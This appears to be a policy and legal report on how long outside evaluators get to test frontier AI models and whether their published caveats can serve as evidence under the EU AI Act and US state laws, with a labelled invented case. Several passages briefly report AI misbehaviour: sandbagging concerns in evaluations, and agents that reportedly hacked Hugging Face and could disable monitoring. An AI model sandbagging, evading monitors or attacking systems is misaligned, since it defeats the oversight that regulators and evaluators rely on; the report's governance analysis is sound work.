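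The developer must normally provide the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and can remove material only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can provide the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model, including the safety margin, but does not have to describe evaluators' time and access. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after the release that evaluators had, for example, three days to test the model.

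The public gets less information, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. An evaluator's caveat may then be the only public sign that the evaluator had little time. Such a caveat is a good reason to ask questions, even when it proves little by itself.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has used such caveats to argue for stronger public powers. In its comments on a draft EU regulation on the Commission's own access to models, it cited METR's warning that a test it ran on o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" as a reason for officials to have access to model weights and infrastructure. The institute did not present the warning as proof that OpenAI had broken a rule.

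### Published windows compared with 20 business days

The table converts some of the published windows into business days, ignoring public holidays. Most of the windows come from miclchen's list. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from METR and NPR.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Published window | Business days | Share of 20 days | Released after Article 55 took effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
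| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | 25% | No |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% | No |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% | No |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Fewer than 5 | Under 25% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% | Yes |
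| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sept 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 | 50% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | SecureBio | Four days | 4 | 20% | Yes |

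None of these windows reaches 20 business days, though GPT-5's may have come close. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the model's release on 7 August, but miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until then.

Longer access is possible. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's outside red-teamers worked with snapshots from different stages of training, starting in early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before the launch on 13 May. But miclchen inferred that period from the dates and didn't know how long any one person had access.

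Whether an evaluation window shorter than 20 days is a breach depends first on the model's release date. When METR spent a week evaluating GPT-4.5, neither the Code nor the duties in Article 55 applied. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so an old window may be weak evidence of what the developer must do today.

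The developer must also have signed the relevant part of the Code and used the evaluator to meet Appendix 3.5. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are the shortest window in the table, at 15% of the benchmark. If Anthropic had given another qualified evaluator enough time on the same risks, it could argue that UK AISI's test was additional to the required evaluation. The Code's text does not settle whether that argument would succeed, but it requires adequate time for "independent external evaluators" and does not limit this to the first one.

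Signatories need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so an evaluator who tested the previous model might need to examine only what has changed. This could justify a shorter evaluation period for a minor update, but not for a new model with a large gain in hacking ability.

A 15-day window is therefore weak evidence of a breach, because ordinary differences in method or preparation could explain the missing week. A three-day window for a flagship model is much stronger evidence, and should at least lead an official to ask which other evaluators covered the same risks and for how long.

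### What evaluators ask for in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, by Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and dates version 1 to 4 December 2025.

AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" when evaluators assess "substantially novel systems". The Code uses the same number of days but applies it to most risks and methods, whether or not the system is novel. Both texts therefore support 20 business days for a new flagship model, but a developer could more easily defend a shorter test of a small update under AEF-1.

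According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard also requires enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under test. It recommends that evaluators receive system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, as relevant. It also recommends that evaluators be able to train the model further if ordinary users can. This last recommendation does not account for someone who steals a model and retrains it.

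AEF-1 is a private standard, so falling short of it breaks no law. It could become binding if a developer and an evaluator wrote it into their contract. It may also help an official decide what counts as good practice, particularly because evaluators published it before many of the disputes about testing windows. A developer could fairly object to treating AEF-1's number as neutral, because evaluators have an interest in asking for more time and access, though the Code's drafters arrived at the same number.

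### Three levels of access

In several places, the Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means for a particular model. Its glossary links the word to best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of the three.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
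| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box access, with several checkpoints, written reasoning and a version without trained refusals | System prompt, topics in the training data, basic statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | AL1 plus further training and the probabilities of possible next words | AL1 plus internal evaluation methods and settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
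| AL3, "more innovative" | AL2 plus full access to internal states and safety filters | AL2 plus full internal reports, scaffold design and detailed training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the outside result |

Even AL1 includes more than many evaluators have received. Part of the argument for AL1 rests on the Code's rules on testing after release, which explicitly call for access to written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reason that providing these before release would carry similar costs and security risks, so signatories probably have to provide them then too. This is a sensible inference, but Appendix 3.4 calls for such access before release only "as appropriate".

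Every window in the earlier table was too short even for AL1 under this scheme. But an evaluator can reach different levels for different resources. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included the final checkpoint, raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards, so METR had much of what AL1 requires in those respects.

Developers could try to justify a short window by offering more information or deeper access. Charnock and colleagues accept that better information can save an evaluator time and that seeing word probabilities can give more precise results from fewer samples. But they conclude that the different kinds of access can't fully replace each other. Deeper access often takes longer to use, so a developer that opened a model's internals for three days might satisfy a list of access rights without getting a much better evaluation.

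Longer windows delay the release, and they may also leave the evaluator testing a version that differs from the final one, because a model can change a good deal in the 20 business days before launch. Freezing the model for those weeks or repeating the most important tests on the final version would reduce this problem.

Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies can provide AL2 access today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably reduce any that remain. They call AL3 experimental because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They warn that their levels rely on public information and that the Code leaves room for disagreement. An evaluator's statement that it received only AL1 access would therefore be useful shorthand, but it could not prove a breach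 on its own.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

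SB 53 sets no minimum testing window and gives evaluators no right of access. A developer could probably comply while involving outside evaluators very little, as long as it truthfully disclosed this. Under SB 53, an evaluator's caveat about limited time is therefore relevant mainly to whether the developer kept its published promises.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. Suppose the framework promises outside evaluators at least 20 business days with every flagship model, and an evaluator later reports that it had five. That caveat is direct evidence that the developer did not follow its framework. If the framework promised only to consult outside experts "where appropriate", five days would probably not be a breach. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that described a hurried, partial test as a full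 independent evaluation could face a separate claim. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under this arrangement, a developer that makes a precise promise takes on more legal risk than one that makes a vague promise, even if the first gives evaluators more time. Developers may respond by removing numbers from their frameworks, which would make evaluators' caveats less useful as evidence.

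New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is also built around published safety frameworks. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it does not specify a number of testing days. None of the testing windows in the table could breach it, because they all closed before it takes effect.

Illinois will go further on outside checks. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent third-party compliance audits and publish summaries.

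A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations and, unlike a capability test, may not involve running the model. For example, the auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised and whether the records support its conclusions. If the auditor reported that the developer had withheld its testing logs, that caveat would concern the developer's own assessment much more directly than a complaint from METR about a short testing window. But an audit also needs enough access to be useful. MINT Research describes an argument by Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing organisation AVERI, that rules of this kind demand security and privacy without explaining how to achieve them. She urges policymakers to require deep access through secure systems that let an auditor examine sensitive material without copying it.

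AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that certification give developers some protection in lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill set a minimum testing period for evaluators.

Federal action could still weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal those laws, so a developer that stopped complying because of it would take a considerable risk. Congress can override state laws by statute, and a court can block a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

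The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An evaluator's complaint that its access was too short might embarrass a company that signed, but could not by itself support a legal claim under the accord.

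## Could a regulator or court use a caveat as evidence?

As of December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have ruled on whether an evaluator's caveat is admissible or how much weight it deserves. Predicting how one would rule therefore means applying rules written for other kinds of evidence. Under those rules, a caveat could probably serve as evidence in both the EU and the United States, though mainly about the outside test itself.

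An invented case shows how this might work. A developer called Norwell releases a model called N4 in the EU and California in October 2026. Norwell has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its published safety framework promises outside evaluators at least 20 business days with every flagship model. Its system card reports that N4 scored 52% on a hacking test, below the 60% at which Norwell would add safeguards, and claims that outside testing supported this result. The card also prints a statement from Tarn, a nonprofit evaluator:

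> We had four business days with N4 and could not train it further. Success rates on our longest tasks were still rising when our access ended. We expect that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

The first two sentences report facts that Tarn observed. The last sentence is an opinion about tests that Tarn never ran, and American courts in particular treat facts and opinions differently.

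### From a caveat to an EU investigation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

A caveat might first reach the Commission through its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can alert the Commission if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Tarn's statement alone would probably not be enough, because it describes the limits of a test, not a danger. The panel would have a better case if it pointed out that N4 was only eight points below Norwell's threshold and that Tarn's scores were still rising.

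Even without an alert, the Commission can use Article 91 to require documents and other information from a model's provider. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could ask how Norwell elicited N4 in its own tests, and the answers would be far better evidence of that work than Tarn's statement.

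Article 91 applies to the provider, so the Commission can't use it to make Tarn hand over its logs. The Commission could get Tarn's report from Norwell, and Tarn could volunteer the logs if its contract allowed. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors, and Tarn's staff would probably qualify. The Commission's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a member of the public who had only read the system card could not use it for this. A company that had built a product on N4 could complain under Article 89.

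If Norwell's answers were insufficient, or if the Commission wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could itself evaluate N4 under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and to the computers that host it, including every level of access that Norwell's employees have. It can specify how much traffic the system must handle, and it can make Norwell switch off logs that would reveal what the officials are testing.

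The Commission could therefore keep training N4 until its scores levelled off, which Tarn could not do. If N4 then scored 65%, the Commission would no longer need the caveat to show that the model was more capable than its system card suggested. It would still have to show that Norwell could reasonably have found this out before the release.

Tarn might not be able to carry out that evaluation for the Commission. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, the regulation requires it to consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could exclude the evaluator who knows N4 best, though they don't disqualify an expert automatically. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments.

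### Corrective measures and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to make a provider reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order the risk reduction only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A caveat can help persuade the Commission to carry out that evaluation, but can't replace it.

The Commission can also take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement (one based on a first look at the evidence) and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Four days of outside testing would not establish that risk.

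Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. If Norwell's turnover were €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. A caveat could help to prove negligence if Norwell received it in time to act on it. If Tarn sent its draft a week before the release, and Norwell neither extended its own tests nor widened its safety margin, the Commission could argue that Norwell had ignored a specific warning. If Norwell first saw the caveat on release day, the Commission could make that argument only about what Norwell did afterwards.

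The Commission might find it easier to prove that Norwell had given misleading information. If Norwell claimed in response to an Article 91 request that Tarn had 20 days with N4, Tarn's statement would directly contradict that claim. The Commission could then fine Norwell for the false answer without proving that anyone had under-elicited the model.

Norwell would have a chance to respond. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules, including the rights to know the grounds for a decision and to be heard. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Norwell could attach the logs of its own tests. If these showed that it had trained N4 further until the scores levelled off, it would have a strong answer to the caveat.

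Norwell would also see much of the evidence against it. The European Commission's regulation entitles the company to every document cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential material removed. Norwell's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, under strict terms. Anyone who volunteers a document accepts that the company may see it. Norwell's experts would therefore probably examine Tarn's logs for broken tools, false successes and wrong dates.

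The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. Tarn's records from October 2026 could therefore still be used as evidence in 2036.

### How much weight EU courts would give the caveat

The procedural regulation contains no rule on how to weigh evidence. EU courts would probably apply the approach they use in competition cases, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies.

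Two judgments set out that approach. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2004), a case about a steel-tube cartel, the court applied the principle of free evaluation of evidence, under which the only test of evidence is its reliability. Dalmine had objected to a document from an anonymous informant, but the court held that the informant's anonymity might reduce the document's weight and did not make it inadmissible. In *Cimenteries CBR v Commission* (2000), about a cement cartel, the court considered who had written a document, in what circumstances and to whom, and whether it seemed sound and reliable on its face.

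Judged by its origin, Tarn's statement is good evidence about its own test but poor evidence about Norwell's internal tests, which Tarn never saw. A statement from UK AISI might carry more weight than one from a private evaluator with a commercial interest, but it would also be poor evidence about the developer's work if the institute had not seen that work.

Tarn's statement is also more credible because Tarn wrote it within days of the test, before any dispute had started. If Tarn had first complained a year later, after criminals had used N4 in an attack, a court would have more reason to suspect hindsight. The unfavourable parts could also be more credible because Norwell reviewed the text before publication and did not correct the number of days.

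It matters who a caveat was written for. Tarn wrote its statement for the public, and may have included a general warning to protect its reputation. A private email asking Norwell's safety team for two more weeks because the scores were still rising would probably be better evidence. It would show what Norwell knew and what Tarn thought was missing while there was still time to act. In cartel cases, too, some of the most damaging documents are ones the writers never expected outsiders to read.

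The statement appears fairly reliable because it is specific. A court could check the four days against access records and the rising success rates against Tarn's logs. The forecast of higher scores is less certain, but Tarn gives a reason for it. A routine caveat without such details would deserve little weight.

A court would probably accept that Tarn had four days unless Norwell produced records showing otherwise. It might also accept that Tarn's result was too low. But in competition cases the Commission must prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. The caveat alone would not prove that Norwell's testing was inadequate. The court would consider it with the other evidence, so it could still help confirm an internal message or log showing the same problem.

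### The American hearsay rule

In American courts, admissibility is a much larger obstacle. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Tarn's printed statement is hearsay if California offers it to prove that Tarn had only four days.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and would probably sue Norwell in state court, where the California Evidence Code would apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, could sue in federal court, where the Federal Rules of Evidence would apply. It could also bring a case before its own administrative judge, who may admit hearsay that is relevant and reliable enough to use fairly.

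Courts normally admit a party's own statements against it, so Norwell's claims in the system card should be easy to admit. But the card also contains Tarn's statement, and each layer of hearsay must be admissible on its own. No court has applied these rules to such a caveat, so the last column of the table is this report's analysis.

| Route | Federal rule | California Evidence Code | Likely result for Tarn's statement |
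|---|---|---|---|
| Norwell adopted it | 801(d)(2)(B) | § 1221 | Probably admissible for the facts; less certain for the opinion |
| It is a business record | 803(6) | § 1271 | Doubtful for the published statement; better for Tarn's working records |
| It is a public record | 803(8) | § 1280 | Not available, because Tarn is private |
| It shows notice, not truth | 801(c) | § 1200 | Admissible for that limited purpose |
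| An expert gives the opinion in court | 702 | §§ 801–802 | The best route for the forecast of higher scores |

### A statement that the developer adopted

California's most direct argument is that Norwell adopted Tarn's statement by publishing it. In *Wagstaff v. Protective Apparel* (1985), a federal appeals court held that a company had adopted newspaper articles about its products by reprinting them and giving them to customers. In *Transbay Auto Service v. Chevron* (2015), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a business could adopt a property valuation by giving it to a bank to get a loan, even if the owner had not reviewed its contents. Norwell likewise used Tarn's work to support its claim that N4 was safe to release.

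Norwell could reply that the companies in these cases wanted people to believe the documents, whereas it printed an unwelcome statement for the sake of openness and perhaps labelled it as Tarn's own view. A judge who accepted this might still treat the statement's two claims differently. Norwell controlled Tarn's access, so it knew whether "four business days" was true, and publishing the figure without correcting it looks like agreement. Publishing Tarn's forecast of higher scores is weaker evidence of agreement.

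California's rule requires that the party knew the statement's contents. Norwell could hardly deny knowing the contents of its own system card. The argument would be stronger if Norwell checked evaluators' texts for factual accuracy, as OpenAI says it does. It would be weaker if Norwell had only linked to a report on Tarn's website.

Norwell might also make the caveat admissible by citing Tarn's report in its own defence. If it quoted the favourable findings in federal court, Rule 106 would let the other side introduce any other part of the report that the court should in fairness consider at the same time, even over a hearsay objection. California has a similar rule. A developer would therefore struggle to rely on an outside test while excluding the evaluator's caveat.

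### Notice and misleading descriptions

The hearsay rule does not apply to a statement offered for a purpose other than proving that it is true. California could therefore use Tarn's draft to show that Norwell had received a warning before the release, whether or not the warning was correct. This matters because SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had just read a specific warning would find it harder to show both good faith and reasonableness.

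California could also offer the statement to show that Norwell had misdescribed Tarn's work. Norwell claims in its card that outside testing supported its result. If Tarn wrote in its report that the scores were still rising and that it expected higher ones, a court could compare the two documents without deciding whether Tarn was right. However, the case would be weaker because Norwell printed the limits on Tarn's testing in the same card, so a reader of the whole document would not be misled.

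To win the claim that Norwell broke its promise of 20 days, however, California has to prove that Tarn had less time, so it needs a legal basis for the court to accept the caveat's figure as true.

A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. A jury might hear "we expect higher scores" and conclude that Norwell had hidden a dangerous capability. The judge could admit the statement only as proof of notice and instruct the jury not to treat it as proof of N4's ability. This risk is smaller when a judge decides the case alone, as in California when the state seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law.

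### Business and public records

Courts admit many business records as an exception to the hearsay rule because companies rely on their accuracy. An evaluator's log of when access started, which tasks it ran and which tools failed fits this exception well. The published caveat fits less well because Tarn wrote it to explain the results to readers. Federal Rule 803(6) covers opinions as well as events, but California's rule covers records of an "act, condition, or event", so it is doubtful that Tarn's forecast would qualify there.

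Some of the best records, such as server logs, may not be hearsay, because courts in California and the federal system have held that information a machine generates automatically is not a person's statement. Server logs could show that Tarn's account worked for only four business days, and other logs could show that N4's success rate rose with each increase in the token budget. California would still have to prove that the logs were authentic and accurate. If it did, it might not need the caveat to prove any fact about the test.

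If CAISI had written the statement instead of Tarn, the public-records exception might apply. In federal civil cases, this exception covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation. The Supreme Court held in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) that those findings can include conclusions and opinions. Norwell could argue that voluntary testing under an agreement is not an investigation, or that the report is too tentative. Federal courts have excluded interim staff reports that did not represent an agency's own findings. The joint American and British report on o1 could face the same objection because it described its tests as preliminary.

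California's public-records exception covers records made by public employees as part of their duties. The state's definition of a public entity includes foreign public entities, so UK AISI's records could qualify. Like the business-records exception, this one suits a record of the testing dates better than a prediction about an untested set-up.

This route matters more for government evaluators because their staff are harder to compel to testify. Federal agencies can restrict their employees' testimony in cases where the United States is not a party, and a state court generally can't override those restrictions. A California court would have even more trouble compelling a British official to testify.

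### Live testimony and expert opinion

If a member of Tarn's staff testified, the court would not need the printed statement to establish the facts. The witness could describe the four days, the broken tools and the experiments that Tarn dropped. Both sides could also question the witness, which they cannot do with a published caveat. In cross-examination, Norwell would probably ask whether the witness had seen its internal results, and the witness would have to answer no. California's lawyer could ask what Tarn would have done with 16 more days, and a detailed answer might be far more persuasive than the caveat.

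The forecast of higher scores requires expert knowledge. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges often ask whether a method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern it and whether the field accepts it.

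Tarn's expert could meet some of these tests. Another team can check the forecast by running the same checkpoint for longer, and experiments by UK AISI and others show that larger token budgets often raise hacking scores. The Code of Practice and AEF-1 provide some standards for testing time. The error rate is the weak point, because nobody has run an experiment that varies only the length of the testing window. A court might therefore allow the opinion that Tarn's result was probably too low but exclude a claim that N4 would have scored 65%.

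California's Supreme Court similarly held in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) that judges must exclude speculative expert opinion. It upheld the exclusion of an expert who had forecast enormous lost profits for a small dental-implant company by comparing it with the industry's leaders. An expert who estimated N4's hidden ability from tests of much larger or newer models would invite the same objection. California also applies a stricter test to new scientific techniques, which must be generally accepted among specialists. Norwell might argue that this test applies to a novel measure such as METR's time horizon.

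The state could instead hire an expert who had not tested N4. In California, the expert could rely on general knowledge about elicitation. But under *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the expert could not present specific facts from someone else's report as true unless other evidence proved them or a hearsay exception applied. The expert could explain why four days is usually too short, but the state would have to prove separately that the testing lasted four days.

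*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025) reported that the state's attorney general intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to strengthen the state's own expertise. If these hires could get access to N4 and repeat the test, their results would be much more useful than an argument about what Tarn might have found.

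None of these rules prevents a regulator from opening an investigation. An attorney general who finds a caveat suspicious can demand internal records without first proving that the caveat would be admissible at trial. This is probably the most practical use of a caveat in both legal systems, because the records can show what the developer itself did.

### American cases so far

In February 2026, a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it called long-range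 autonomy, and that this model had not shown that ability.

The dispute was mainly about the wording of OpenAI's framework, which the company called "ambiguous", and an evaluator's caveat could not settle that. But OpenAI's defence also depended on a negative test result. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. If an outside evaluator had specifically stated that those tests ended too early, the statement would have been relevant to this part of the defence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

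Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its complaint, as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". If Florida proves this, it will have direct evidence about OpenAI's own testing, which an outside evaluator's caveat can't provide.

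Florida's attorney general also accused OpenAI of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to Fortune (2026). This is an argument about notice, and a caveat that reached a developer before release could support a similar one. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes its allegations about the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge, and its other allegations "upon information and belief". Anyone can check what a company published, but a state may need documents or witnesses to prove what happened inside the company.

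Federal and state inquiries widened after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and that Iowa's attorney general is leading a group from 15 states that wants information from OpenAI. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said that developers have a responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

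California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance and requests a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 was of limited use in this case because, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

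In its lawsuit over the containment of dangerous models during testing, California is using OpenAI's own publications against it. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A state could use a caveat in a system card in much the same way. However, the case is not about under-elicitation. If anything, California alleges that OpenAI knew how capable its models were.

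The California Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, published statements may be most of what a regulator has at the start of a case. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI company had found. The court has not ruled on the claims.

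### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission has come closest to examining evaluators' caveats. On 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its powers took effect, it sent its first formal information requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

The Commission did not publish the recipients' names at first, but later confirmed that they included Anthropic and OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions to these two companies covered external evaluation. It also describes a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. A Commission official said the Act would apply if such a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. This dispute matters less for most caveats because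 they concern models that developers later released.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has warned that companies under competitive pressure might release products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that she also referred to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this takes. Clear guidance on time would make a caveat such as Tarn's easier to use, because officials could compare its four days with the Commission's figure.

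On 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 noted that the requests alone did not establish any breach. If the Commission asked each company how much time and access it had given its outside evaluators and its own staff, officials could compare the two groups, which they cannot do from a published caveat alone.

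## How do contracts shape what evaluators can say?

The European Commission can ask a developer for an evaluator's full report. Almost everyone else must rely on the published version, and the evaluator's contract with the developer largely determines what that version contains. Two evaluators with the same four days of access might publish very different caveats because only one needed the developer's permission.

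### The terms that matter

Tarn, the invented evaluator, wants to publish three statements about its evaluation of Norwell's model N4: Tarn had four business days, success rates were still rising, and Tarn expects more effort would produce higher scores. Its contract could affect each statement.

Most evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), promising not to reveal the developer's non-public information. A broad NDA could even cover the dates of access. The contract may also let the developer review the evaluator's draft. If the developer can only comment, the evaluator can ignore the comments, but if the contract requires the developer's approval, the developer can block publication.

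A redaction right is narrower, because Norwell can remove passages but can't block the rest. What it can remove depends on the grounds the contract permits. If Norwell may remove only trade secrets, it would struggle to justify deleting "four business days". If it may remove anything non-public, it could delete those words and hide the conflict with its promise of 20 days.

Tarn may also negotiate a right to say that Norwell removed something. Without that right, readers can't tell whether a report without a caveat originally had one. Timing matters too, because a caveat that appears two months after a release comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at launch.

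Contracts may limit how evaluators can use staff interviews. Suppose a Norwell engineer tells Tarn that the internal team also had only a week. That would be much better evidence about Norwell's own testing than Tarn's caveat, but Tarn might not be allowed to publish it.

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, especially since an evaluator may also work for their competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes code names for unreleased models and separate copies of METR's code that only the people working on an evaluation can open. These precautions probably also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work.

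### METR's agreements with OpenAI

In its first evaluations, of GPT-4 and an early Claude model, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR later described this work as "informal pilots" or research collaborations, and said nobody should regard it as an audit. An evaluator with no right to publish its findings can't freely publish a caveat either, so the lack of a public warning from that period is weak evidence about METR's access.

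By August 2025, METR was publishing detailed reports, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said that these cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Still, the reasoning extracts might have helped readers look for sandbagging, and the missing context might have shown how far METR had got by 1 August.

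OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so nobody should interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

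METR's account is good evidence that OpenAI did not interfere in this case. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would have done if METR had reached an alarming conclusion, because OpenAI would then have had a motive to use its right. METR based its judgement of the risk partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If any of those scores were still confidential, OpenAI may have been able to block the report's most important conclusion.

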